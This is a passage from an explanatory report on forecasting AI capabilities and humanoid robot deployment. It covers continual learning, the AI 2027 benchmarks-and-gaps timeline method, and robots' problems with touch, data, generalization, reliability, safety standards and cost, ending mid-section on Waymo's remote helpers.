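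METR said it had no confidence in the 12-month conclusion, and Anthropic had removed from the published version most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The measure also covers easily checked tasks, so it could overstate the improvement. We can learn little from it about whether AI systems are also gaining the judgement they lack.

### Learning on the job

Continual learning would mean that an AI system itself keeps improving with experience, as a new employee does by making mistakes and being corrected. After six months, the employee knows things that nobody wrote down. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, although the model can use the text in its context, and products can save notes for later sessions.

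The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, argued that the main obstacle to replacing office workers is AI's lack of continual learning, the ability to keep improving on the job. He compared training current models to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions based on what went wrong. No student would learn to play from such instructions. He guessed that AI could do his small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032. Patel named continual learning as the condition his forecast depends on, so a breakthrough in it should bring his 2032 date forward a lot.

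Dario Amodei gave the opposing case on Patel's podcast in February 2026. He thought developers had a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two, but might not need to, because a model learns a great deal in training and its context can hold as much text as a person would take days or weeks to read. His example was programming, where AI had progressed rapidly without on-the-job learning, partly because the code contains much of what a newcomer must know.

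Measurements from 2026 support him on individual tasks. Nguyen and Fithian write that METR's method gives an agent the same prompt each time it attempts a task, so memories of past work can't explain the growth in time horizons. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power to keep agents for three months, or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

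This evidence doesn't settle whether an agent can hold a whole job. A test that starts afresh every time can't measure how much an agent would benefit from six months' experience. OpenAI's internal tasks depend on local knowledge, so low success on them is what we would expect if Patel is right, but unclear instructions and broken tools would produce the same result.

A better test would put one agent in a workplace for six months without replacing the underlying model. If its success rate on new tasks rose as quickly as a new employee's, it would have the missing ability, whether through changed parameters or good notes. If the rate stayed flat and the employer kept the agent in the job anyway, Amodei would be right that the job didn't need that ability. If it stayed flat and a person had to keep stepping in, Patel's gating condition would still apply.

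### Learning from few examples, and LeCun's objection

AI systems generally need far more data than people to learn a comparable skill, a weakness researchers call poor sample efficiency. A teenager, for example, can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He estimated that a system that learns as well as a human was five to twenty years away. AI systems need this ability to do jobs with few records to train on, such as running an unusual factory or handling a new kind of legal dispute.

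Amodei replies that the comparison is unfair because humans start with brains shaped by evolution, so a model's initial training corresponds partly to evolution and partly to childhood learning. Once trained, a model can often pick up a new pattern from a few examples in its context. The ARC-AGI puzzles test a similar ability by showing a rule in a handful of examples, and AI systems have improved quickly on them. But the puzzles are short and self-contained, so good scores on them don't show that a system could learn a trade.

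Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) reports Yann LeCun's broader objection that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. He thinks a system must learn how the world behaves, largely from video and other sensory data, so that it can predict the results of its actions and plan. He has also argued in talks that errors compound. If a model has a probability e of going wrong with each word, its chance of still being right after n words is (1 − e)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

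Ord's half-life model has the same form, with minutes of human work in place of words. The weak point in the argument is that the formula sets no lower limit on e. A half-life of 59 minutes means a failure rate of about 1.2% per minute, and a half-life of 40 hours means about 0.03%. If the reported 40-hour figure is right, the rate has fallen roughly 40-fold since early 2025, although METR's tasks have changed in between. Compounding errors have not kept language models from longer tasks so far.

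His claim about the physical world is harder to refute with software tasks. It is also compatible with early dates for automating office work, because a system could do an accountant's job without human-level intelligence in his sense. A system built around a language model, with no separately trained model of the physical world, should refute him if it learned an unfamiliar practical skill from about as much experience as a person needs, such as learning to drive in 20 hours. Both sides would first have to agree on what counts as a language model, since developers already train their systems on images and reward them for completing tasks.

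### From a benchmark to a job

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published a method that gives missing abilities their own dates. It was part of the research behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, with the forecasting company FutureSearch, wanted to date a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any programming task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. Their "benchmarks and gaps" method has four steps:

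1. Estimate when AI will match the best human scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of seven research-engineering tasks.
2. List the differences between those tasks and the real job.
3. Estimate how long each difference will take to overcome once the earlier ones are out of the way.
4. Add the times, allowing for AI that speeds up the research along the way.

The table follows their list of gaps. The months are round numbers that illustrate the calculation, though Lifland's own medians were roughly this size.

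| Gap | What the system must also handle | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Projects that take a person about a month, with 80% success | 18 |
| Engineering complexity | Much larger bodies of code | 3 |
| Feedback | A vague description and no ready-made tests | 6 |
| Parallel projects | Several projects that depend on each other | 1 |
| Specialisation | The exact work that AI companies do | 2 |
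| Cost and speed | Many more agents than human engineers, each working faster | 7 |
| Other gaps | Anything missing from the list | 5 |

The total is 42 months, so if AI reached the RE-Bench target at the end of 2026, the superhuman coder would arrive in mid-2030. If AI made research 1.5 times as fast on average, the total would shrink to 28 months and the date would move to spring 2029. The forecasters used wide ranges and simulated the sum many times. Lifland and Jurkovic's medians fell in the late 2020s, and FutureSearch's in the early 2030s.

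Critics can change any estimate they dispute. For example, someone who thinks that judgement without feedback will take five years can replace the 6 with 60, which raises the total to 96 months. The final row includes time for problems nobody has thought of, which most predictions omit. Learning on the job has no row, so Patel would have to add one or put it under "other gaps".

The numbers are the weakest part of the forecast. The forecasters estimated most of the gap sizes by judgement rather than from measured rates, and the largest gap depended on how fast time horizons would grow. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, an online critic writing as titotal (2025) objected to the assumption that this growth might keep accelerating. With some settings, the curve rose steeply within a few years almost regardless of its starting point.

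After METR tested GPT-5 in August 2025, a commenter in tdo's thread pointed out that the accelerating curve in *AI 2027* required an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of the year, and GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 then reached only 27 minutes. These early results seemed to support the critics. But if Naam's reading of METR's chart is right, Claude Mythos Preview reached 4 hours early in 2026, so the curve was only some months too early on the benchmark at that point. The error was much larger for real work. Naam calculates that the original scenario now overstates the length of real research tasks by a factor of more than 100.

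His figures also offer a way to measure a gap. If the benchmark horizon at 80% is 33 times the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks, the real horizon is five doublings behind, or about 20 months at four months per doubling. If the real horizon doubles only once a year, it will take five years to reach the benchmark's present level, and the benchmark horizon will have grown further by then.

In December 2025, AI Futures replaced the method with a model that extends METR's trend to the time horizon that the forecasters think full automation of coding requires. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the group as calling METR's benchmark "the best benchmark currently available" for extrapolating to very capable AIs. The new model also simulates how computing power, human researchers and AI assistance drive progress. Its date for full automation of coding was about three years later than the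 old model's, mainly because the group expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

The new model connects better to measurements, but it combines many of the old gaps into one number, the required horizon. If a forecaster raises that number from one year of human work to eight, the predicted date moves later by three doubling times. A reader can't tell from the number alone whether the forecaster raised it to account for vague instructions, large bodies of code or a lack of learning on the job.

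## Which unsolved problems hold back robots that work with their hands?

AI agents can finish some software tasks that take a person days. The most impressive robot demonstrations involve tasks that take people several minutes at most, according to Understanding AI. Robots have improved much faster at running. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in summer 2026, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than any human has. The fastest robot at the 2025 games took more than 20 seconds.

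A forecaster could learn little about housework by extending that trend, because a running robot's surroundings barely react to it. Brian Machado, head of the robot maker Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI that "the floor doesn't do anything". A pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water each behave differently when a hand grips them. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, said robots can do acrobatics that most people would find very difficult, yet struggle with something as simple as picking up a Coke can.

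Floors are also easy to simulate, so developers can let a virtual robot fall over millions of times, reward whatever keeps it upright, and copy the resulting controller to a real machine. Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin told AIhub (2026) that most modern humanoids walk with learned controllers. He listed training in simulation and much better hardware among the causes of their recent progress.

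Simulation works badly for handling objects. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg attributes this to the difficulty of modelling contact. When a gripper closes on something, the result depends on exactly where the surfaces meet, how the materials deform, and how friction varies with microscopic roughness. These are very hard to measure, so a simulation can look realistic and still get the physics wrong. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

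Training robots in simulation has limits even for gymnastics. The Economist, in a report that the Hindustan Times republished, describes what Jim Fan of Nvidia calls the "blind gymnast" problem, in which a robot performs its routine as if blindfolded and crashes when it meets a kerb or a child that the simulation did not include. Some developers now train robots in world models, which generate an interactive video of a whole scene, but these models struggle with situations outside their training data.

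On the three-grade scale, transfer from simulation counts as demonstrated for walking but not for general object handling. A forecast that relies on simulated practice should give success rates for the same tasks in simulation and on a real robot. If the two rates stayed close for soft and slippery objects, developers could replace a lot of slow real-world practice with simulation.

### Hands and touch

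In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks argued that robots trained mainly on video will not learn to use their hands well. Video records how hands move but does not capture their sense of touch. At the time, the humanoid maker Figure planned to teach its robots from first-person video of people, and Tesla had workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they did tasks such as folding a T-shirt.

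Brooks compares this plan with three earlier successes of machine learning: transcribing speech, labelling images and generating text. He points out that engineers first put the data for those systems into a helpful form, although people often describe the systems as learning everything from raw data. Speech systems split sound into frequency bands, using techniques from telephone engineering. Image systems have a built-in structure that makes them treat a cat in one corner like a cat in another, and language models start from text cut into common parts of words. Long before these systems, people could also record sounds, pictures and words and reproduce them elsewhere. Nobody has an equivalent technology for touch, so Brooks thinks developers lack both the right data and a suitable form for it.

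Brooks also has evidence that touch matters. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In a film from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. He concluded that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away, after September 2035.

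The film only partly supports him, because the woman did light the match, after about 28 seconds. This suggests that feeling in the fingertips is a pacing factor for this task. But she could still feel with the rest of her hand and had learned to handle small objects with her sense of touch intact, and a robot trained on video has neither advantage.

Some robots now do quite delicate work without a sense of touch. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes Physical Intelligence's newest robot foundation model, a large model trained on many robot tasks that turns images and instructions into movements. It receives camera images and the robot's joint positions, and it controls grippers with two parallel fingers to fold laundry, make espresso and peel vegetables. Laundry is weak evidence against Brooks, who accepts that a robot can see whether it has a good grip on a towel. Peeling a cucumber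 is better evidence, because the blade has to press with roughly the right force. None of these robots is a humanoid, so his forecast still stands, but a good deal of useful work may not need touch.

Observers also disagree about how good robot hands are. The Economist writes that the best ones match or surpass the dexterity of a human hand. Citing Ludovic Righetti of New York University, it adds that they cannot match a human hand's sensitivity, since a person can easily find a single grain of sand by touch. Newman calls current hands "a pale imitation" and says none comes close to the human hand's combination of flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability. He writes that some companies have fitted thousands of touch sensors into a fingertip, but none has made them tough enough for heavy use.

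Much of this disagreement is about what "dexterity" means. If it means the number of ways the fingers can move, Newman's own figures support The Economist, since some robot hands have 27 degrees of freedom and a human hand has roughly two dozen. The evidence is much weaker if dexterity means what a hand can do with those movements. In May, Genesis AI (2026) claimed human-level manipulation for its model and human-sized hand, and offered as evidence its own video of a robot cooking a 20-step meal and playing the piano.

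Finger movement is therefore close to demonstrated, but nobody has yet shown how to build human-like touch that survives daily use. Researchers are collecting the kind of data Brooks wants. One group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology attaches a robot hand to a glove, so that the wearer's fingers move the robot's fingers while sensors record what they touch.

A forecast should cite a robot's success rate and speed on tasks that people do largely by touch, measured after its hand has done hundreds of hours of work. A robot would meet the condition for fine work if it could take a match from a full box and light it 99 times in 100, in under 15 seconds each time. If it had learned this from video, with no touch sensors, its success would also refute Brooks's argument.

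### Training data

Goldberg accepts that learning from large datasets will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he argues that it may take a long time because robots have far less data to learn from. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. Robots need recordings that combine video with the commands sent to their motors, and the largest such dataset reported as of August 2025 contained about one year of data.

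The first number is easy to check roughly. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the largest known text datasets of 2024 held about 17 trillion tokens. Someone who read 250 words a minute, or about 330 tokens, and never slept would need:

17 trillion tokens / (330 a minute × 526,000 minutes a year) ≈ 98,000 years

Several robots working together collected the one-year dataset in less than a year. If developers went on adding one year of data annually, they would need 100,000 years to match the language models. Goldberg uses this figure to show the size of the gap, and a large fleet would change it completely:

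years needed = 100,000 / (number of robots × share of the day each one works)

Working eight hours a day, 10,000 robots would take 30 years, Tesla's planned practice fleet of up to 20,000 would take 15, and 100,000 robots would take three. If the 10,000 robots never stopped, they would take ten years.

The formula treats every hour as equally useful, so it overstates the value of data from fleets that repeat one job. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. That data may help a robot stack packages, but it includes no cooking. Goldberg still recommends starting with commercially useful robots that combine machine learning with conventional engineering, then extending them to similar tasks as they collect more data. The Robot Report describes a companion article in which other roboticists summarise the heated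 debate over whether to rely on more data or on conventional engineering.

Human video would fill more of the gap. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, a third of what he is looking for. However, developers would have to recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from flat pictures, and Goldberg says researchers don't expect to solve that problem in the foreseeable future. Simulation could, in theory, fill the whole gap. A thousand virtual robots running at 100 times normal speed would generate 100,000 years of experience in a year, but that experience would include all the errors about contact described above.

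Another source of data is recordings of people doing ordinary activities while wearing cheap devices on their hands. The company Generalist pays for these recordings and had more than half a million hours of them by April 2026.

| Source | Years of data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Largest robot dataset reported by August 2025 | 1 | Very small |
| Ambi's machines, over four years | 22 | One kind of work |
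| Generalist's recordings, April 2026 | 57 | People's movements, not a robot's |
| 10,000 robots, eight hours a day for a year | 3,300 | Robots need varied work to do |
| YouTube | 35,000 | No precise movements or touch |

Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* declared in November 2025 that robotics was "no longer limited by data". By Goldberg's measure, this was far too early. The company then had 270,000 hours and was adding more than 10,000 a week, or about 59 years of data annually. At that pace it would reach 100,000 years of data in about 1,700 years. If its total doubled every year, it would need only about 12. The company said collection was accelerating, but its totals for November and April imply about 10,600 hours a week in between, which is hardly any faster. (The April figure is a minimum, so the true pace may be higher.)

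But robots may not need 100,000 years of data. π0.7 starts from a model that has already learned from text and images, so it doesn't have to learn what a fridge is from robot data. The best evidence for this is how little robot data new models need for each task. Generalist's GEN-1, released in April 2026, learned each of its tasks from about one hour of robot data. It averaged 99% success at servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones, compared with 64% for the previous model and 19% for a model with no earlier training.

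These are the company's own figures for tasks it chose, and it says other tasks it tried did not reach 99%. GEN-1 also had more computing, better algorithms and practice by trial and error, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from more recordings.

The earlier GEN-0 work isolates the effect of data better. Generalist trained versions of the model on different amounts of data and found that the error in predicting the next movement followed a power law:

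L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

Here L is the error, D is the amount of data, and D_c and α are constants fitted to the results. A power law lets a developer predict how far the error will fall with more data, but a useful reduction may require far more data. If α were 0.2, halving the error would take 32 times as much data, and if it were 0.1, about 1,000 times as much. The prediction error also can't be converted directly into a success rate, although Generalist found in blind tests on real robots that more data raised the success rate too.

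Variety seems to matter at least as much as volume. When Ai and colleagues retrained their model without the most varied fifth of its robot data, it did much worse on unfamiliar short tasks than a version trained without a random fifth. In another test, they gave the model more and more laundry recordings of declining quality. It kept improving if each recording was labeled for speed and quality, but without the labels, extra data could make it worse. A forecast based only on hours of data would miss the effects of variety and labeling.

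The data problem is easing, and a forecast should state how many hours of robot data a new task takes to reach a given success rate. Generalist reports that GEN-1, which came five months after GEN-0, matched it in some tests with a tenth of the task-specific data. Data would no longer be a gating condition if outsiders could choose 100 household tasks and a robot reached 99% success on nearly all of them with an hour of practice or less per task.

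### Generalization

In May 2026, a writer for Understanding AI watched a robot from the Chinese company Galbot work in a pharmaceutical warehouse. It took boxes off a shelf and put them in a chute for delivery workers. It moved one box about every 40 seconds, or about 90 an hour. Galbot says newer installations are twice as fast. But Galbot had to train the robot to pick up each new product the warehouse stocked.

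Low speed slows progress here but doesn't block it, since a buyer can compensate with a second robot. Retraining is a bigger obstacle to putting robots in homes. If the warehouse adds 500 products a year and each takes an hour of robot data, one building needs 500 hours of data collection a year, which a company might accept. But a household robot would meet new objects every week, with no engineer there to retrain it.

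Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) called generalization the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility and dexterity. A year later, π0.7 often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks it had seen in training. Its success rate was 60% to 80% on unfamiliar tasks, or on familiar tasks with a robot that had never done them.

One of those tests compared the robot with people. Physical Intelligence had trained π0.7 to fold shirts with small, light arms, and then gave it a pair of heavy industrial arms for which it had no folding data. The model succeeded 80% of the time. Ten experienced operators, who had also done robotic folding only on other robots, controlled the same heavy arms remotely and succeeded 80.6% of the time. This is an impressive result for the software, but the operators were working through unfamiliar arms with clumsy grippers. People using their own hands would rarely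 fail, so the robot is still worse than a person at folding shirts.

Another test shows how hard it is to tell whether a task is new to a robot. Researchers asked a robot running π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task they had never recorded. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the robot did only part of the job, after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through each step, and the researchers could then use those instructions to train it to work alone. After a long search of the training data, they found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, and related ones in a public dataset. Ai and colleagues admit that with so much data, they can't say definitively which tasks are unseen.

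Sergey Levine, another co-founder of the company, thinks robots have reached a turning point. He told a reporter, in an article reprinted by BusinessGhana, that once a model starts to recombine what it has learned, its abilities grow "more than linearly" with data. For example, a robot that learns 20 actions and 50 objects, and can combine them freely, can do up to 1,000 tasks after learning only 70 things. One more action adds up to 50 more tasks. In practice many combinations fail, and the gap between 90% and 60–80% gives some idea of how many.

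Generalist's next model, GEN-1.5, needs even less help. *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* (Li, 2026) reports that a researcher can demonstrate a new task once, in 3 to 12 seconds, and the robot will attempt it without further training. After learning to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, it used a banana the same way. Given a dustpan, it pushed the blocks onto it with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl. Ted Xiao, who used to work on robotics at Google DeepMind, called learning from one demonstration a "holy grail" of the field. But a few seconds of demonstration can't teach a robot to grasp, and Generalist compares the process to reminding the model of something it almost knows how to do.

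Generalization is improving, but nobody has published a steady rate of improvement. To raise success on unfamiliar tasks from 60–80% to 99%, developers would have to halve the failure rate between four and five times. A forecast should give the success rate on homes, objects and tasks that outsiders choose after training ends, alongside the rate on familiar ones. Independent testing has become easier since October 2026, when Physical Intelligence began letting other people run its latest models on their own robots. The condition would be met if the two success rates were equal and high enough for the milestone.

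### Tasks longer than a few minutes

Rebuilding an engine or assembling kitchen cabinets takes a person hours. GEN-1 has packed car parts for more than an hour without help, but it was repeating the same short task. When a robot builds a cabinet, each step depends on the ones before, and the robot has to remember which screws it has tightened after a panel hides them.

Robots currently have little memory for long tasks. π0.7 can use up to six earlier images from each camera, taken one second apart. For longer periods, Physical Intelligence compresses the robot's observations into text, giving a model up to 15 minutes of memory, according to Understanding AI. In March 2026 the company reported tasks longer than ten minutes. Unfamiliar tasks are harder. Ai and colleagues say that just telling π0.7 to cook a sweet potato would not work, because the job has several stages and takes up to five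 minutes.

Errors also compound, as they do for software agents. A robot that succeeds at each of 100 steps 99% of the time finishes the whole job only 37% of the time. If it notices each failure and can retry the step once with the same chance of success, it finishes 99% of the time. But some failures, such as dropping an egg, can't be fixed by trying again. Generalist says GEN-1 recovers from some mishaps it never saw in training, for instance by putting down a badly held washer and grasping it again. A forecaster should therefore ask how often a robot recovers, as well as how often it fails.

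Some people in the industry expect general AI to solve the planning problem. Theophile Gervet, the president of Genesis AI, told Understanding AI that robotics companies should concentrate on tasks of five to ten minutes, and that he expects general AI companies to provide the long-term planning. Alex Gajewski of the robotics laboratory Pantograph told The Economist that he thinks existing AI can chain robots' actions together once the robots are reliably dexterous, and that a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself in less than two years. His prediction at least names its main condition, reliable dexterity. The Economist also reports some evidence for relying on general AI. OpenAI's Astra, which was not designed for robots, can teach itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a robotic arm.

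Understanding AI doubts that planning and movement will separate so neatly, because people often change their plans based on something they discover during a small step. A plumber who feels a thread slipping knows that the next hour's work has changed. A planning system told only that the step failed may repeat it and ruin the pipe. A missing sense of touch could matter here too, since the planner can't use information that the hand never collected.

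This condition is improving for trained tasks of around ten minutes, but nobody has shown a method that works for jobs of several hours in unfamiliar places. A forecaster should treat the condition as intractable for those jobs unless the planning systems that Gervet and Gajewski expect turn out to work on real robots.

A prediction should cite a time horizon for physical work done without human help. A robot would meet the condition for many household and workshop jobs if it could assemble unfamiliar furniture that takes a person two hours to put together, and succeed 80% of the time. Going from a five-minute horizon to a two-hour one takes about 4.6 doublings. That would take about a year and a half if robots doubled their horizon every four months, as software agents have recently done, but more than four years at one doubling a year. Nobody has yet published a series of measurements that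 would show which pace is closer.

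## What separates a working robot from one in daily use?

A robot that assembled unfamiliar furniture in front of judges would still have to show buyers that it could work reliably every day. The Economist's report in the Hindustan Times points out that doing a task once is much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years, and that a dusty factory or a greasy kitchen makes it harder still. The same report cites the research firm Counterpoint, which found that over 60% of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainers, researchers and collectors of training data, leaving less than 40% for all other uses, including paid work in factories and warehouses.

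### Failures per day

Generalist reports an average success rate of 99% for GEN-1. At that rate, a robot that performs 300 operations a day would fail three times a day, compared with about once a month at 99.99%.

failures per day = operations per day × (1 − success rate)

Somebody has to deal with each failure. The table assumes that this takes ten minutes and that a helper works an eight-hour shift.

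| Success rate | Failures at 300 operations a day | Helper's time per robot | Robots per helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 a day | 5 hours a day | 1.6 |
| 99% | 3 a day | 30 minutes a day | 16 |
| 99.9% | 2 a week | 3 minutes a day | 160 |
| 99.99% | 1 a month | 18 seconds a day | 1,600 |

The last column is optimistic because it ignores the time spent walking between robots and assumes that no two fail at once, but it shows why the required success rate depends on who helps. At 90%, the helper's wages would probably cancel most of the savings. In a factory with technicians on site, 99% might be good enough, and going from 99.9% to 99.99% would save only a few minutes of labour per robot each day. In a home, where the owner has to do the rescuing, 99% would mean about three rescues a day, which is too many. An owner who would accept one a month needs 99.99%.

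Remote help can lower the threshold for daily use. The Hindustan Times reports that some companies already pay workers in low-wage countries to oversee small fleets of semi-autonomous delivery vehicles. Remote help works only for failures that someone can fix from a distance. A remote worker can tell a robot to try another grip, but can't sweep up a broken glass unless the robot is able to sweep.

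Demonstrations are also too short to measure high success rates. If a robot completes n operations without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes 300 operations without a failure, or one day's work for a robot that does 300 a day. Showing that it is below 0.01% takes 30,000, or 100 days.

Brooks (2025), in *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient*, gave the rule of thumb that a robotic technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration to become cheap and work 99.9% of the time. Each further nine takes ten more years, so 99.99% takes at least 20. He based this on his experience of building robots and gave no data for it. Learned systems may improve faster, since Generalist reported going from 64% to 99% in about five months in its own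 tests, but nobody has published a comparable figure for robots that have worked for years.

### Wear, heat and batteries

Wires that bend repeatedly will eventually break. Reflex, a company in Brooklyn that makes a wheeled humanoid, wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends. If each operation bends a wire 20 times, 20 million bends would take about nine years at 300 operations a day. But a warehouse robot that moves a box every 20 seconds for 16 hours a day would reach that number in under a year.

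Some faults appear only after long use, so a short demonstration would not reveal them. Agility Robotics found that a few of its robots fell over when they crouched, then worked normally once they stood up. Understanding AI reports that a circuit board in the leg had flexed over thousands of steps until crouching disconnected a cable.

Robots can last much longer than that. Brooks reports that a Sawyer, an upper-body robot made by his former company Rethink Robotics, had 35,236 hours on its clock when an Oregon factory shut it down in late 2025. That is six years at 16 hours a day. Sawyer had no legs, so a forecaster could use its record as a target for walking robots, but not as evidence that they can reach it.

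Heat limits how much of the day some robots can work. A year or two ago, Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, could carry a box of a few kilograms for about five minutes before it had to cool down for 30 to 60 minutes. Operators now get five to 15 minutes of work for every ten minutes of rest. The share of time spent working has risen from roughly 8–14% to 33–60%, but a buyer would still need two or three robots to keep one position filled. Understanding AI cautions that the problem may be worse for Unitree, which uses cheaper parts, than for other makers.

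Brooks wrote in January 2026 that humanoids had a battery life of minutes rather than hours and couldn't recharge themselves. Short battery life needn't prevent deployment if a robot can swap batteries or take turns with another robot, so it is usually a pacing factor. A forecast should include the hours a robot works per day, accounting for rests and charging, and the number of robots needed to cover a shift.

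### Standing next to a walking robot

Brooks advises staying three metres from a full-size walking robot because its legs can hit someone if it falls. People have springy bodies, with tendons that store energy from one step and release it in the next. Brooks writes that today's humanoids are stiff by comparison and keep their balance with powerful motors, which pump in a lot of energy to correct a stumble. If the correction works, the legs get rid of the excess energy by pushing against the ground. If the robot falls anyway, its legs can accelerate through the air and hit whatever is in the way.

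Many people have stood safely beside a half-size humanoid, but a full-size one has eight times the volume and mass (2³) because every dimension doubles. Brooks calculates that keeping it upright also takes eight times the energy. It could take even more, because a limb's strength depends on its cross-section, which only quadruples, so the larger robot needs proportionally thicker legs.

The energy released when a robot topples grows even faster. It is proportional to mass times height, so doubling every dimension of the robot multiplies the energy by 8 × 2, or 16.

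Real robots don't follow this scaling exactly. *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead* (Jacobs) lists the G1 at about 4 feet tall and 77 pounds. Tesla's Optimus is 5 feet 8 inches, or 1.42 times as tall. A G1 scaled up to that height would weigh about 220 pounds, but Optimus weighs 125, so its fall would release about 2.3 times as much energy as the G1's, instead of four times.

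Lighter robots are therefore a partial answer to Brooks. He replies that they can't carry much or support an elderly person getting out of bed, which is one of the main jobs people want humanoids to do. His argument would be stronger with measurements of the forces in actual falls, but the physics is sound. Even the makers keep people away from their robots. Agility's robots work inside safety enclosures, and 1X has made its home robot light and flexible but is still excluding families with young children from its testing programme.

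A balancing robot can't safely use the emergency stop found on industrial robots, a red button that cuts power to the motors, because it falls over without power. Rethink's robots had a circuit that used the current from their own moving motors as a brake, so their arms didn't drop suddenly. Brooks thinks something similar may be possible for walking robots, but somebody has to invent it. A wide wheeled base keeps a robot upright without power, but it can't handle stairs or rough ground.

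Agility plans to have its robots slow down or stop when a person comes near. In a reply to Brooks's September 2025 essay, someone from the company called 24 months a conservative estimate for a robot that could safely leave its enclosure in an industrial setting. Brooks answered that all timelines are conservative "until they are not". The estimate points to roughly autumn 2027, which makes this forecast easier to check than most.

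### The missing safety standard

No international safety standard yet covers industrial robots that must actively balance. BSI, the British standards body, describes the gap in a published proposal. One standard covers driverless trucks but excludes balancing robots, another covers industrial robots but not the risks of moving around, and a third covers robots outside industry.

The new standard is ISO 25785-1. Novanta, a supplier that sits on the working group, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that drafting began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which implies publication around mid-2028. In mid-2026, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) listed it as a committee draft under review.

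When finished, the standard will cover only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, not homes or shops. A second part, on how to install the robots for particular uses, will follow. Someone predicting when walking robots will be used in care homes therefore can't treat the standard's publication as permission to use them there.

The lack of a standard doesn't prevent every kind of deployment. Agility's representative noted that the industry already accepts robots in enclosures, and 1X aims to put legged robots into homes by the end of 2026 without waiting for new rules. The standard matters most for milestones that require walking robots to work beside employees. Brooks doesn't expect such robots to be certified until there is a safer way for them to walk.

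### The cost of deployment

The average price of Unitree's humanoids fell 72%, from 593,400 yuan (about $82,600) in 2023 to 166,400 yuan in 2025, according to the Hindustan Times. But Ani Kelkar, a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that the machine accounts for only about $20 of every $100 spent on deploying robots. Jacobs reports that the other $80 goes on safety systems to protect people from fast, heavy equipment.

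A 72% fall in the price of the machine would save $14.40 of that $100. Halving the other costs would save $40. A robot that can safely work without a fence could therefore reduce the total more than a very cheap robot that needs one.

Kelkar's estimate covers robots in general, so it may not fit humanoids, which weigh less than many industrial machines and might need less safety equipment. Understanding AI gives a looser estimate, that a robot's price has historically been well under half the cost of deploying it. Neither figure is broken down by type of robot. A forecast that relies on falling prices should give the full cost per hour of useful work, including installation, repairs and the people who deal with failures.

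Forecasters disagree widely about how quickly humanoid robots will come into use. The consultancy FEV expects about a million to be working worldwide by 2035, while Musk has said that Tesla could be making a million a year by 2030. Agility, among the companies furthest along with paying customers, had deployed hundreds, according to Jacobs.

### What the forecasts for self-driving cars left out

The roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins, quoted by Understanding AI, say that robotic manipulation now feels like self-driving cars did in 2015. By then, dozens of start-ups had entered that field, and their cars could already drive themselves in impressive demonstrations. Several prominent people gave dates for when self-driving cars would arrive.

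| Forecast | What would happen | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Urmson, head of Google's self-driving project, 2015 | His team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son wouldn't need a driving licence in four and a half years | Where the cars would operate, and what the team still had to solve |
| Ford, 2016 | Mass production of a car without a steering wheel by 2021 | Where it could drive, and who would help if it got stuck |
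| John Zimmer, president of Lyft, 2016 | Autonomous cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years, and by 2025 car ownership would "go the way of the DVD" | Permits, and how the cars would become cheap enough |

Zimmer at least gave a reason, since he expected driverless taxis to become so cheap and common that people would stop buying cars. Urmson's statement was more of a goal than a forecast. But none of the three named a condition the public could check before the deadline.

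All three missed their dates. Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions from 2017 by car and technology executives, 18 of which were due by the end of 2025. He says none of those 18 came true. He chose the list and applies a strict definition of "driverless", so another judge might accept one or two, but it would be hard to argue that the predictions were right overall.

### Remote helpers and the San Francisco power cut

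When one of Waymo's cars can't resolve a situation, it can ask a remote worker, who answers questions and makes suggestions but doesn't steer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that in February the company had about 70 of these workers on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 cars. Half of the workers are in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

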